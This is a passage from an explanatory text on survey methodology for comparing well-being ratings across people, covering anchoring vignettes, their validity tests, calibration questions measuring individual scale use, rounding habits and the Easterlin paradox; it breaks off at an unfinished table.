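Surveys regularly find Danes to be among the most satisfied people in Europe. Angelini, Cavapozzi and colleagues (2011) ask in *Do Danes and Italians Rate Life Satisfaction in the Same Way?* how much of this comes from the way Danes use the scale. They analysed answers collected in 2006 and 2007 from 5,606 people aged 50 and over. Respondents rated their own life satisfaction on a five-point scale from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied", then rated that of two fictional people.

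In one vignette, John is 63, and his wife died two years ago. His children and grandchildren visit regularly, but he has heart problems and no money for extras. In another, Carry is a 72-year-old widow with her own house, many friends, regular holidays and arthritis. Nearly 80% of Danes thought Carry was satisfied or very satisfied with her life, compared with fewer than 40% of the French.

The table shows each country's difference from Germany before and after the correction, in units of the model's random error. A positive figure means higher life satisfaction than in Germany.

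| Country | Rank before | Rank after | Difference before | Difference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1 | 5 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Sweden | 2 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Netherlands | 3 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Belgium | 4 | 7 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Germany | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Spain | 6 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Poland | 7 | 8 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| France | 8 | 3 | −0.19 | 0.29 |
| Czech Republic | 9 | 10 | −0.25 | −0.45 |
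| Italy | 10 | 9 | −0.46 | −0.08 |

The correction moved Denmark from first to fifth and France from eighth to third. Denmark and Italy had been at opposite ends of the table, 1.08 units apart, but the correction reduced the gap to 0.13, which could be due to chance. The data are not precise enough to rank the five countries in fifth to ninth place against one another.

Both models compare people with the same age, health, wealth, family circumstances and so on, and estimate the difference their country makes, so these are not rankings of national averages. If Danes are more satisfied than Italians because they are healthier, neither column includes that advantage.

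Angelini and colleagues also simulated how people would answer if everyone used one country's thresholds. With Danish thresholds, more than 95% of people in every country would call themselves satisfied or very satisfied. With Italian thresholds, the share in Poland would fall from about 96% to 60%. The simulation gives each person the average satisfaction of people with the same characteristics, which probably makes these shares more extreme than a real survey would find, but the choice of thresholds clearly matters a great deal.

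The new ranking's accuracy is harder to check, because life satisfaction has no objective measure comparable to an eye test. Angelini and colleagues point out that the new ranking is closer to the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and national income. The rank correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.90. This is modest support at best, because there are only ten countries and the index does not measure satisfaction. If Danes, for example, are unusually content for reasons unrelated to income or schooling, an accurate ranking should differ from the index.

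### Students and voters

In PISA, the international study of 15-year-olds, researchers also used vignettes to rescale students' ratings of their teachers. This substantially changed the order of countries on teacher support, and Asian countries ranked highest. The rescaled ratings also correlated more positively with mathematics scores. The rescaled ratings might have measured teaching better, but students who read carefully may also both rate vignettes more consistently and do better at mathematics.

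The political scientists John Aldrich and Richard McKelvey had already used a similar idea in 1977. They used the positions of election candidates as shared reference points to correct where voters placed themselves on political issues. King and colleagues see a weakness in this, because politicians often try to look different to different voters. The fictional people in a survey designer's vignettes have no reason to do this.

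Lin and Lee (2023), in *Anchoring Vignettes as a Diagnostic Tool for Cross-National Incomparability of Survey Measures*, used vignettes in nine European countries to study how people place themselves on a left-right scale. They found relatively small differences in how Western Europeans used the scale when the question was about policies. Correcting for these differences would change little in either the rankings or the gaps. Left-right positions may be easier to compare than satisfaction because policies are concrete and Western European countries have similar political debates.

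Researchers still use vignettes to study health. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults*, published in 2026, uses them to study questions that ask people to rate their general health from "excellent" to "poor".

### Correcting one person's rating

Most of these results concern groups, and the statistical model suits groups best. In King and colleagues' version, thresholds depend only on measured characteristics, so two Dutch women of the same age and education get identical thresholds even if one gives high ratings much more readily. Kapteyn and colleagues added a term for personal differences that the measured characteristics do not explain. Its standard deviation was 3.6, compared with 10 for unexplained differences in work disability itself on the same scale, so personal standards varied considerably even among similar people.

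King and colleagues offer a way to estimate one person's latent level. They combine the person's answer with the model's prediction for people with the same characteristics, and give the prediction more weight when those characteristics predict levels well. This reduces error on average. But two people who gave identical answers could receive different estimates because one was older or had more schooling. A planner who used these estimates to weigh people's interests might find the difference hard to defend to the person who lost out.

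The planner could avoid this by asking everyone to rate vignettes and using only each person's own answers, but random error would then be a problem. The woman who rated the two characters 3 and 7 and herself 6 has a position of 0.75. Had she felt slightly different that day and rated herself 5 or 7, her position would have been 0.5 or 1. Someone who rated the characters 5 and 6 would move from 0 to 1 by changing their self-rating from 5 to 6.

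These errors largely average out across hundreds of respondents, but they average out for one person only if that person rates many vignettes. The guide's optimistic guess is that four vignettes may be enough for a survey if each respondent rates just one, which adds about one question to the interview. That design can correct a comparison between countries if the survey measures the characteristics that predict people's thresholds, but it cannot place a respondent between two vignettes because each respondent rates only one.

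## Tests of whether vignettes mean the same thing to everyone

A vignette correction can create a difference between two people who are equally well off. Suppose Ana and Ben each rate their own life from 0 to 10, then rate two fictional characters whose latent levels are 40 and 80. Ana's latent level is 60, and she rates everyone by dividing their latent level by 10. She gives the characters 4 and 8 and herself 6, so her position between them is (6 − 4) / (8 − 4) = 0.50. Ben also gives himself a 6, but he gives the characters 5 and 9. His position is (6 − 5) / (9 − 5) = 0.25, so the correction puts him below Ana. Whether the correction is right depends on why he rates the characters higher than she does.

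| Why Ben gives the characters 5 and 9 | Ben's latent level | Is the correction right? |
|---|---|---|
| He rates everyone, including himself, one step higher than Ana would | 50 | Yes |
| He pictures both characters as 10 units better off than Ana does | 60 | No |
| He rates other people one step higher than he would rate himself | 60 | No |

Vignette equivalence fails if Ben pictures the characters differently, and response consistency fails if he is more generous to other people than to himself.

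In a chapter about work disability, Kapteyn, Smith and van Soest treated differences between American and European vignette ratings as differences in how people use the scale. The economist Angus Deaton replied in a comment that people might describe their own disabilities accurately, while Americans are tougher on others than Europeans are. He found both interpretations equally plausible and did not know how to choose between them.

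Vignettes are also short, so respondents have to fill in missing details and may draw on their own circumstances. Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues (2015), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research*, give the example of a character who sees a doctor once a year. People in a rich country may picture a healthy person having a check-up, while people in a poor country may picture someone who is often ill.

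### Comparing ratings with an objective measure

Researchers can test for unequal generosity if they have another way to measure people's true levels. Van Soest, Delaney and colleagues (2007), in *Validating the Use of Vignettes for Subjective Threshold Scales*, did this with drinking. About 3,500 students at University College Dublin completed the study's online survey in 2006. They reported how many drinks they had on a typical day when they drank, and described their drinking on a five-point scale from "mild" to "extreme". They then used the same scale to rate the drinking of fictional students who had a stated number of drinks on a night out.

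Among students who usually had 7 to 9 drinks, 19.6% called their own drinking excessive or extreme, and 19.2% said the same of a character who had 7 to 10. Among all students, 38.7% said so of that character. Heavy drinkers therefore had more lenient standards, but they applied them equally to themselves and others. Among students who had 10 or more drinks, the two ratings differed more, at about 48% for their own drinking and 40% for a character who drank as much.

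The vignette correction also raised the correlation between students' modelled ratings of their drinking and the modelled number of drinks from 0.636 to 0.734. A formal test still rejected the model that assumed response consistency and also assumed that the two questions measured the same thing. Van Soest and colleagues mainly doubt the second assumption, because the number of drinks per occasion leaves out how often someone drinks. They kept their favourable view of vignettes in the published version, *Validating the use of anchoring vignettes* (2011).

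Vignettes did worse in a study of memory and mobility. In *Slipping Anchor?*, Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011) analysed survey answers from older people in England, 1,782 of them about difficulty concentrating or remembering things and 1,280 about difficulty moving around. Respondents also rated three vignettes on each topic.

The survey included nine tests of mental functioning, such as recalling a list of ten words and naming as many animals as possible in a minute. For mobility, it had a timed walk and questions about specific tasks, such as climbing a flight of stairs. If two groups had the same results but rated themselves differently, Bago d'Uva and colleagues attributed the difference to the thresholds each group used to rate itself. They then estimated each group's thresholds from its vignette ratings. If response consistency holds, the two sets should match.

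People did not judge themselves and the vignette characters by the same standards, either for memory and concentration or for mobility. For example, people under 65 without a job reported more difficulty with memory and concentration than their test scores predicted, but they did not apply the same standard to the vignette characters. They may have overstated their difficulties to justify not working, which vignettes can't correct for. But the tests may also have missed some real difficulties, and the same pattern did not appear for mobility.

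This test assumes vignette equivalence and that the objective measures capture all the relevant differences between groups. Bago d'Uva and colleagues therefore ran a weaker test that needs neither assumption, because it compares only the distances between thresholds. It rejected response consistency for mobility but not for memory and concentration. Passing this test is only limited evidence of response consistency, because it would not detect Ben's generosity to other people, which moves all his thresholds for the characters by the same amount.

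The correction also lowered the correlation between self-ratings and the objective measures, from 0.508 to 0.459 for memory and concentration and from 0.421 to 0.401 for mobility. These changes are small, but a useful correction should have raised the correlations.

The two methods disagreed most about ethnicity. White respondents judged the vignette characters more severely than other respondents did, but they were not similarly severe about themselves. The vignette correction therefore suggested that ethnic minorities had much worse memory and mobility. The correction based on objective measures did not confirm this. However, only about 20 people in the larger sample and 15 in the smaller one were not White, so this result should carry little weight.

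Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues found better agreement among mostly older adults in China, Ghana, India, Mexico, Russia and South Africa. They compared thresholds from vignettes with thresholds based on eye tests, timed walks and similar measures. When the countries were combined, the two sets had very similar spacing for eyesight and mobility, although they clearly did not match for eyesight in Russia. But the researchers had to add a constant to line up the two sets, so the comparison could not show whether people were more generous to others throughout the scale, and Deaton's objection remains open.

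### Comparing the order and spacing of vignettes

Researchers can test vignette equivalence without an objective measure. The simplest check is whether people put the characters in the intended order. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues ran this check on World Health Organization surveys of 52,388 people in ten countries and an American survey of 4,528 people. In the World Health Organization surveys, about a quarter of people rated the vignettes on any one topic. The table shows the share of people who got the order right on the five topics that both sources covered, with ties counted as correct.

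| Topic | Ten countries, five vignettes | United States, three vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | 63% | 91% |
| Mobility | 70% | 78% |
| Depression | 69% | 86% |
| Sleep | 44% | 71% |
| Memory | 66% | 91% |

The ten-country surveys covered eight topics, giving 80 combinations of country and topic. In 40 of these, fewer than 60% of people put the vignettes in the right order, and in only five did more than 80% do so. The problem also occurred in rich countries, with 60% of people getting the order right overall in the Netherlands, compared with 59% in Ghana. Some of these mistakes must be random. Five vignettes are also harder to order than three, so the American figures are not directly comparable with the others.

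Two people can also agree on the order but picture the characters very differently. Bago d'Uva and colleagues designed a stricter test based on the distances between characters. If everyone pictures two characters the same way, the distance between them should be the same in every group. The researchers set one character's level to zero for everyone, then estimated how far from it each group placed the others.

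The English vignettes failed this test for both topics, even though more than 93% of respondents had put them in a consistent order. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues applied the test to vignettes on eight topics in the ten countries and five topics in the United States, and the vignettes failed on every topic. With samples this large, even trivial differences would be statistically significant, but many of these were substantial. One example is the distance between the characters with the most and least pain, measured in standard deviations of the random error in how people perceive a character. Among men under 50 who had completed only primary school, this distance was 4.5 in Russia, 3.5 in Ghana, 2.2 in India and 1.3 in Mexico.

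The Mexican figure may reflect a misunderstanding. Some Mexicans may have thought the most severe answer, "Extreme/Cannot do", meant that they could not answer the question. Only 14% of Mexicans chose it for the character with the most pain, compared with 49% of people elsewhere. This misunderstanding would not explain the other differences. Several vignettes mention things that vary between countries, such as reading newspapers or getting pain from using a computer.

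Groups within the United States also differed. Among White men under 60, the distance between the characters with the most and least pain was 2.6 units for those with no degree or diploma and 3.7 for those with a graduate degree. A correction that treats this as a difference in how the two groups use the scale could distort a comparison of their health.

Even the stricter test can miss a failure of vignette equivalence. Ben would pass it if he pictured both characters as 10 units better off than Ana does, because the distance between the two characters would still be 40. The test also can't identify which vignette people understand differently, so researchers can't fix the problem by dropping one.

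### Qatari citizens and refugees in Germany

*A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* (2016) examines whether people rate vignettes differently even within a small, homogeneous population, where cultural differences should cause little variation. It uses three nationally representative surveys of Qatari citizens from 2013 to 2015, with questions about economic well-being and political influence. Age, sex, education and social class all accounted for important differences in how people used the scales, and ignoring these differences led to misleading conclusions.

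This is good evidence that a shared nationality does not make people's ratings comparable. But it relies on vignettes to measure how people use the scale, so it can't show that vignettes measure this correctly. Qataris with different levels of education may have pictured the characters differently, as Americans seem to have done.

In *Reducing Cross-Cultural Comparability Bias Obtained with Measurement Invariance Analysis*, Menold, Biddle and colleagues (2023) checked vignettes against another method of testing whether answers are comparable. They surveyed refugees in one German state about their experiences of health care, such as how long they had waited to see a doctor. Of these, 183 answered in English and 121 in Arabic.

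*Measurement-invariance analysis* uses several questions about the same thing and models each answer as:

answer = intercept + loading × latent level + random error

The analysis tests three increasingly strict conditions. The questions must group together in the same way in both languages, then have the same loadings, and finally the same intercepts. A different loading is like a stretch of the scale, and a different intercept is like a shift. Researchers need all three conditions to compare the two groups' average levels.

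Menold and colleagues' analysis rejected all three conditions for the original answers. When they replaced each answer with its position among the vignettes, the analysis rejected none of them. When they instead accounted for people's demographic characteristics, it still rejected the first two.

These results are encouraging, but with only 304 people the analysis could easily have missed remaining differences. It could also miss an error that affected all the questions in a similar way. If Arabic speakers pictured every patient in the vignettes as better treated than English speakers did, all their corrected answers would be too low, and their health care could wrongly appear worse.

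### Designing better vignettes

Several researchers have tried to improve the vignettes in response to these failures. Bago d'Uva and colleagues point out that phrases such as "has difficulty" and "often makes mistakes" are almost as vague as the answers they are meant to anchor. They recommend stating what a character can and cannot do, and how often problems occur. The drinking vignettes partly did this by stating a number of drinks. This is harder for life satisfaction, because the facts of someone's life do not determine how satisfied they are.

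More detail in a vignette does not always help. Grol-Prokopczyk (2018), in *In Pursuit of Anchoring Vignettes That Work*, gave 2,550 people in Wisconsin different versions of vignettes about general health, some of which mentioned specific conditions or procedures. According to *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults*, a Swedish study, her work indicates that general vignettes are less likely to violate either assumption than those that name a disease. The Swedish vignettes therefore described things like tiredness, pain and enjoyment of life. A named disease may mean something different to people who have had it or who live where treatment is poor.

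Survey designers have also tried to get people to judge the characters as they judge themselves. The English survey told respondents to imagine that each character had the same age and background as they did. This could improve response consistency, but it also invites each respondent to picture a different person, which could undermine vignette equivalence. *Age and Sex Effects in Anchoring Vignette Studies* (Grol-Prokopczyk, 2014) found that matching characters to respondents sometimes appeared not to work or made the results harder to interpret. The Irish students judged the same amount of drinking more harshly when the character had a woman's name.

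Another option is to show the vignettes before the self-rating, so that people have the same examples in mind when they judge themselves. Daniel Hopkins and Gary King tested this with questions about political influence and economic class. Bago d'Uva and colleagues report that this order made the corrected answers more likely to show the expected relationships with people's social and demographic characteristics. This is indirect evidence, because the expected relationships could be wrong.

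Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, replaced text vignettes with pictures in a cross-cultural experiment. People distinguished three levels of health more clearly in the pictures, and response consistency also seemed to improve. But different groups still interpreted the pictures differently, so vignette equivalence remained a problem. The pictures also greatly reduced survey time without making the correction worse. The time saved is important because the full method can require many vignettes. Menold and colleagues note that a seven-question scale with five vignettes per question would need 35.

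None of these changes fully answers Deaton's objection. Pictures and clearer wording can help people see the same character, but someone who sees the character correctly may still judge other people more harshly than themselves.

### Where a correction can be trusted

A vignette correction is best justified when researchers can collect an objective measure of the topic from some of the respondents. They can then check whether the correction brings ratings closer to that measure before applying it to everyone else. Corrections passed versions of this check for drinking in Dublin and eyesight in China and Slovakia, but not for memory and mobility in England.

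When no objective measure is available, a correction is safer between groups that at least perceive the same distances between characters. Some pairs of countries passed the spacing test on particular topics, such as Ghana and South Africa on mobility, and France and the Netherlands on sleep. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* reports that vignette equivalence held within some African and Asian countries but not between countries. Researchers therefore need to repeat the test for each comparison.

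Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Corrado and Weeks, who applied the spacing test to life satisfaction vignettes in 11 European countries. The vignettes failed the test for all 11 countries together but seemed comparable within some small groups of countries. This makes it risky to trust a complete corrected ranking of countries, such as the one that moved Denmark from first to fifth.

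Researchers can still use vignettes to diagnose a problem without correcting for it. If two groups rate the same characters differently, their self-ratings may not be comparable. Researchers can also check whether a conclusion holds with and without the correction. For example, the Dutch reported more work disability than Americans either way. The size of the gap is less certain, and both results could be wrong even though they agree.

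These tests compare groups, so none of them shows that a correction works for a particular person. If Ana and Ben have the same age, sex and education, a set of vignettes could pass every test and still give Ben the wrong position. None of these studies tested response consistency for the strength of people's preferences. For that, a planner would also need an independent measure of how much each person cares.

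## Calibration questions: measuring how each person uses a scale

Respondents may picture the character in a vignette differently, but a grey circle on a screen is much less open to interpretation. If one person rates its darkness 40 out of 100 and another rates it 60, they probably see much the same circle and use the numbers differently. Benjamin and colleagues call a question whose true answer is the same for everyone a *calibration question*. They used 18 of them to measure how 3,358 people in the United States use a rating scale.

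### Circles, curves and memory

The respondents, workers on Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, Mechanical Turk, took the survey in the second half of 2022. They used a slider from 0 ("Lowest level possible") to 100 ("Highest level possible") to rate 33 aspects of their lives over the past year, such as "How satisfied you are with your life" and "You not feeling anxious".

The calibration questions used the same slider. Nine were visual questions about the darkness of three circles, the curviness of three sets of lines, and the size of three regions on a fictional continent. The other nine were vignettes about memory, access to information, and crime. These vignettes described the respondent's own life with a few details changed, unlike most vignettes in earlier surveys.

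People who gave higher numbers to the visual items also tended to give higher numbers to their own lives, although how someone rates a circle should be unrelated to how happy they are. The correlation was only 0.12, but with a standard error of 0.02 it is unlikely to be due to chance. People who spread out their ratings of the visual items also tended to spread out their ratings of their lives, again with a correlation of 0.12.

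The same two correlations were 0.39 and 0.46 for the vignettes. People may use the scale more similarly for vignettes and for their own well-being because both concern how a life is going. But they may also have filled in missing details from their own lives, as the instructions told them to. A follow-up survey that asked about other people's lives without this instruction found nearly identical correlations. Benjamin and colleagues say this suggests that people fill in the gaps from their own lives even without being told to.

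### Estimating a shift and a stretch

The model compares each person with the average respondent. Let w be the average rating that all respondents would give to something. One person's rating of the same thing is approximately:

rating = 60 + shift + stretch × (w − 60) + random error

The average respondent has a shift of 0 and a stretch of 1. The model measures shifts at about 60 because people's shifts and stretches are uncorrelated there. The standard deviation was 7.9 points for the shift and 0.29 for the stretch, so about 95% of people had a stretch between 0.4 and 1.6. The table shows how differences of about one standard deviation change a person's ratings, leaving out random error.

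| Respondent | Shift | Stretch | Rating where the average is 30 | Rating where the average is 60 | Rating where the average is 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 1 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Higher numbers | 8 | 1 | 38 | 68 | 98 |
| Wider spread | 0 | 1.3 | 21 | 60 | 99 |
| Narrower spread | 0 | 0.7 | 39 | 60 | 81 |

Age, income, education and the other characteristics in the survey explained only 7% of the variance in shifts and 14% of the variance in stretches. A correction that relies on such characteristics, as King and colleagues' statistical model does, would therefore miss most of the differences between individuals.

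In the follow-up survey, 701 people answered 388 calibration questions on 60 topics. About three-fifths of the differences in how people used the scale were common to all topics, and the rest were specific to particular topics. The common share rose to about three-quarters when Benjamin and colleagues left out the visual items and the vignettes about matters such as government corruption. This may be because people use the scale more consistently across vignettes about personal well-being, or because they project their own lives into those vignettes.

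A larger group of 2,472 people answered the original 18 questions again, typically seven weeks later. About 55% of the variance in the shift (how high people rate things overall) persisted, compared with 88.5% for the stretch (how widely they spread their ratings). The stretch therefore seems to be a fairly stable habit, while the shift varies more from one occasion to the next.

This matters for judging policies by how much people's ratings change. The Unjournal, an organisation that publishes expert evaluations of research, interprets the study as showing that changes in well-being may be easier to compare between people than levels. However, subtracting a person's earlier rating from their later one removes only the persistent part of a shift, and it doesn't remove a stretch at all. If two people both improve by 10 points on the average respondent's scale, the one with a stretch of 1.3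 will report a gain of 13 points and the one with a stretch of 0.7 will report a gain of 7.

### Where the adjustment changes results

Differences in scale use between demographic groups were small near 70 on the slider and larger near 55. Married people show why. Compared with other people who had similar characteristics, their average shift was 1.24 points higher and their average stretch was 0.06 lower. For something that the average respondent would rate 54, married people's ratings would be higher by:

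1.24 − 0.06 × (54 − 60) = 1.6 points

The same calculation gives 0.8 points for something the average respondent would rate 67. Married people's higher shift raises all their ratings, but their lower stretch raises ratings below 60 further and offsets the increase above 60.

Average life satisfaction was about 67 and the average for not feeling anxious was 54, so adjusting for scale use changed the anxiety results more. The table shows how many points higher or lower people with each characteristic rated themselves, with other characteristics held constant.

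| Characteristic | Life satisfaction, before | Life satisfaction, after | Not anxious, before | Not anxious, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 9.7 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| College graduate | 2.1 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Unemployed | −8.3 | −9.2 | −7.7 | −7.0 |
| Each step up in religious attendance (0–5) | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

None of these effects changed direction, but the apparent link between religious attendance and lower anxiety halved. Benjamin and colleagues adjusted only for the ways people use scales across all topics, so habits specific to rating anxiety could still distort the results.

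Adjustment had a much larger effect on estimates of inequality in well-being. The variance of life satisfaction fell from 662 to 274, and the variances of happiness, feeling that one's activities are worthwhile, and not feeling anxious also fell by more than half. About a fifth of the reduction came from removing differences in scale use, and the rest came from removing *response error*, which includes misjudging something and moving the slider carelessly. By this estimate, scale use accounted for about 12% of the original variance in life satisfaction, and response error for nearly half.

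To check the method, Benjamin and colleagues asked people to rate their height on the slider and to report it in feet and inches. They standardized both measures, so a perfect match would give a coefficient of 1. The coefficient was 0.49 before adjustment and 0.85 afterwards. For weight, it rose from 0.40 to 0.91. These results are encouraging, but they overstate how much correcting for scale use helps. The adjustment also divides by a standard deviation from which response error has been removed, which would raise the coefficient even if everyone used the scale in the same way.

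### What straight lines imply about the ends

Suppose Ben's ratings are a straight-line function of Ana's:

Ben's rating = a + b × Ana's rating

If Ana and Ben agree about what deserves a 0, a must be 0. If they also agree about what deserves a 100, b must be 1, and Ben's ratings match Ana's everywhere. So if the relationship is a straight line and their ratings differ anywhere, they must disagree about at least one end of the scale.

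This conclusion follows from Benjamin and colleagues' model, although they do not use it to measure endpoints. The table shows where the lines for the four respondents above reach ratings of 0 and 100 when extended.

| Respondent | Average rating of what they would rate 0 | Average rating of what they would rate 100 | Distance between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Higher numbers | −8 | 92 | 100 |
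| Wider spread | 14 | 91 | 77 |
| Narrower spread | −26 | 117 | 143 |

A figure below 0 or above 100 represents something more extreme than anything on the average respondent's scale. The person with the narrower spread would give ratings of 18 and 88 to what the average respondent rates 0 and 100. If a planner treated everyone's distance from 0 to 100 as equal, each unit on the average respondent's scale would count almost twice as much for the person with the wider spread as for the person with the narrower one.

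The lines may not stay straight all the way to the ends of the scale, which would weaken this argument. Benjamin and colleagues avoided extreme items because they wanted few ratings of exactly 0 or 100, so their data support straight lines mainly in the middle of the scale. Two people might both rate a white circle 0 and a black one 100 but space their ratings of the greys differently. The effects of rank in the laboratory experiments would produce curves of this kind.

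Researchers could test this by adding a completely white circle and a completely black one. If people with a narrow spread rated the black circle 88, they would disagree with others about the ends of the scale as well as the middle. If they rated it 100, their ratings could not follow a straight line from white to black. Range normalization would be inaccurate in both cases, because people whose ratings differ in the middle must either disagree about the ends or space the steps between them differently.

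The circles also don't measure how good anyone's best possible life is. Suppose Ana's best possible life is much worse than Ben's, but both use numbers in the same way. They would rate every circle identically but mean different things by 100 when rating their lives. Visual items can correct for a general habit of giving high or widely spread numbers, but only questions about lives could detect this difference. Those questions have the same problems as vignettes.

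### A precedent from research on taste

The psychologist Linda Bartoshuk dealt with a similar problem in research on taste. Some people, whom she called supertasters, find certain bitter substances much more intense than others do. If the top of a scale is the strongest taste a person can imagine, a supertaster and an ordinary taster may both rate a drink at the midpoint, even though it tastes far stronger to the supertaster. Treating the tops of their scales as equal would hide the difference researchers want to study.

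One of Bartoshuk's solutions was to label the top of the scale "strongest imaginable sensation of any kind". People can then think of a pain or a blinding light, whose intensity is less likely to depend on how sensitive they are to taste. Another was *magnitude matching*, in which people rate tastes and something unrelated, such as the loudness of tones, on the same intensity scale. Suppose two people both rate a drink 50, but one rates a tone 25 and the other rates it 50. If the tone is equally loud to both, the drink is more intense for the person who rated the tone 25.

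Both solutions assume that the standard doesn't vary with taste. Comparing groups requires only that the pains or tones be equally intense on average, but comparing two people requires that they be equally intense to those two. A tone is a better standard for taste than a circle is for well-being, because people can judge both tones and tastes by their intensity. To compare how much people care about outcomes, researchers would need an experience that matters equally to everyone, and it is hard to think of one.

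### Correcting one person's rating

Benjamin and colleagues advise against using their method to correct an individual's rating. The obvious correction reverses the formula:

corrected rating = 60 + (rating − 60 − shift) / stretch

Even with 18 calibration questions, the standard error of a person's estimated stretch was 0.27 on average, almost as large as the true variation between people. If someone with an estimated shift of 0 and an estimated stretch of 1 rates their life 20, the corrected rating is also 20. But if their true stretch is 0.73, the corrected rating should be 5, and if it is 1.27, the corrected rating should be about 29. Benjamin and colleagues therefore estimate averages, variances and relationships for the whole sample, without first correcting each person's answer.

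Estimating both a shift and a stretch requires at least two calibration questions. In the Happier Lives Institute's pilot, people said they would be neither satisfied nor dissatisfied at an average of 5.3 out of 10. If that point meant the same thing to everyone, differences in where people put it could show a shift there, but not how widely they spread their ratings around it.

The Unjournal published two evaluations of the study in November 2025, both strongly favourable. Kaiser (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being"*, describes the method as a major innovation but asks for more diverse and reliable samples and for comparisons with existing methods. Prati (2025), in *Evaluation 2*, praises the study for proposing and testing a solution to a fundamental problem, but is unsure how well the correction would work with only two or three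 calibration questions, all that most large surveys would have room for.

Benjamin and colleagues replied that they would consider these suggestions, especially the one about using fewer questions, while finalizing a revised paper. The revision will include data from the Understanding America Study, a large representative sample. This should help with the concern that the online workers were younger and more educated than Americans overall. But American data can't show whether the method works in poorer countries, which The Unjournal lists as an open question.

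### Whether the steps are equal

A straight-line relationship between different people's ratings does not show that the steps of the scale are equal, since everyone could space them unevenly in the same way. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) used several methods to measure this spacing and found that many people spaced the steps evenly or nearly so, while very uneven spacing was rare. Differences in spacing between individuals were largely unrelated to their measured characteristics.

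Small departures from even spacing can still matter. Kaiser and Lepinteur measure unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of the steps by its largest possible value. The result is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. Suppose each of the bottom five steps on a 0–10 ladder covers 13% of the distance from worst to best, and each of the top five covers 7%. The standard deviation is 3 percentage points and the maximum is 30, so this ladder scores only 0.1, even though each bottom step covers nearly twice the distance of each top step.

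A policy that raised Ana from 2 to 3 on this ladder and lowered Ben from 9 to 7.5 would move Ana up by 13% of the full distance and Ben down by 10.5%. If their endpoints really were equal, the policy would do more good than harm, even though their ladder ratings would show a net loss of half a step.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then examined how uneven spacing would affect more than 40,000 published estimates from over 80 papers. In well-being research, a plausible degree of unevenness could reverse the direction of about a quarter of the results. When they allowed any spacing that kept the steps in order, the share rose to about 60%. More precise estimates were harder to reverse.

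The relative sizes of effects were less reliable than their directions. For example, estimates of how much income would make up for losing a job varied substantially even with plausible spacing between the scale's points. This is a problem for adding up gains and losses, because the total depends on their relative sizes.

The Happier Lives Institute's pilot also found tentative evidence of roughly equal steps. Its 128 respondents used a scale from 0 to 10 to rate three circles whose darkness rose in equal amounts. The average rating rose by 2.63 from the lightest circle to the middle one and by 2.14 from the middle one to the darkest. But people may not perceive equal changes in darkness as equal, so this small difference could come from their eyesight or from how they use numbers.

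### Rounding to 0, 5 and 10

Barrington-Leigh (2024), in *The econometrics of happiness*, argues that people who find numbers difficult often simplify an 11-point scale to its bottom, middle and top. In a Canadian survey of about 93,000 adults aged 25 and over, people with less education chose each of these three numbers more often when rating their life satisfaction.

| Education | Chose 0 | Chose 5 | Chose 10 | Average rating |
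|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 0.88% | 9.1% | 26% | 7.83 |
| Finished high school | 0.46% | 5.7% | 22% | 7.97 |
| Further education | 0.27% | 3.7% | 20% | 8.14 |

The least educated group had the lowest average but the largest share of people at 10. This group was also more likely to choose 0 and 5, and a difference in well-being alone would not easily explain this pattern. Among 15-year-olds in 72 countries, those with lower mathematics scores were also more likely to choose 0, 5 and 10. This supports the idea that skill with numbers affects how people use the scale, though it doesn't rule out other differences between the groups as explanations.

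Barrington-Leigh models the answers as a mixture of people who use all 11 numbers from 0 to 10 and people who use only 0, 5 and 10. Someone in the second group might answer 10 instead of 8, or 5 instead of 3. People who answer 9 could therefore be happier on average than people who answer 10. In one simulation, a third of respondents rounded in this way, and their average rating was 6.8 instead of 7.0. In other cases the error was larger or went the other way, depending on whether more people rounded up or down.

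People still round their answers when given a finer scale. In one survey with a slider from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1, answers clustered at whole and half numbers, even though stopping exactly there took extra effort. Rounding to the nearest half makes little difference, but rounding to 0, 5 or 10 can put someone at an endpoint they didn't mean to choose. A person who thinks of their life as an 8 but answers 10 would score 1 instead of 0.8 under range normalization.

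## Whether the ends of the scale move over a lifetime

One person's reporting function can also change over the years. Real income per person in the United States almost tripled between 1959 and 2008, but the average answer on Cantril's ladder rose only from 6.58 to 7.28. That rise coincided with changes in which survey was used, and there is no clear trend within any one survey. Economists call this combination of rising incomes and flat ratings the Easterlin paradox. Some researchers dispute it, and ratings have risen in some countries, such as those of Central and Eastern Europe.

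People's memories add a second puzzle. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) combines American surveys that also asked people where they had stood on the ladder five years earlier. On average, people put their past lives 0.74 steps below their present ones. If life had improved by that much every five years, the average rating should have risen about seven steps in half a century, past the top of the ladder.

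### Adapting feelings or moving endpoints

Easterlin's explanation is the *hedonic treadmill*, in which people's aspirations rise with their incomes, so they feel no better than before. When they look back, they remember having less money and imagine how they would feel about it now, instead of recalling how they felt at the time.

The alternative is *rescaling*, in which people do feel better than before, but the best life they can imagine has also improved, so they need a higher latent level to give the same rating. When they look back, they remember their old feelings correctly but rate them on their current scale.

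If c stands for a person's circumstances, a for their aspirations, h for the latent level and r for the reporting function, the two explanations are:

- **Treadmill:** rating = r(h(c, a))
- **Rescaling:** rating = r(h(c), a)

Aspirations change how people feel under the first formula, but only what they report under the second. The table gives an example in which the bottom of the ladder stays at a latent level of 0.

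| | Rescaling | Treadmill |
|---|---|---|
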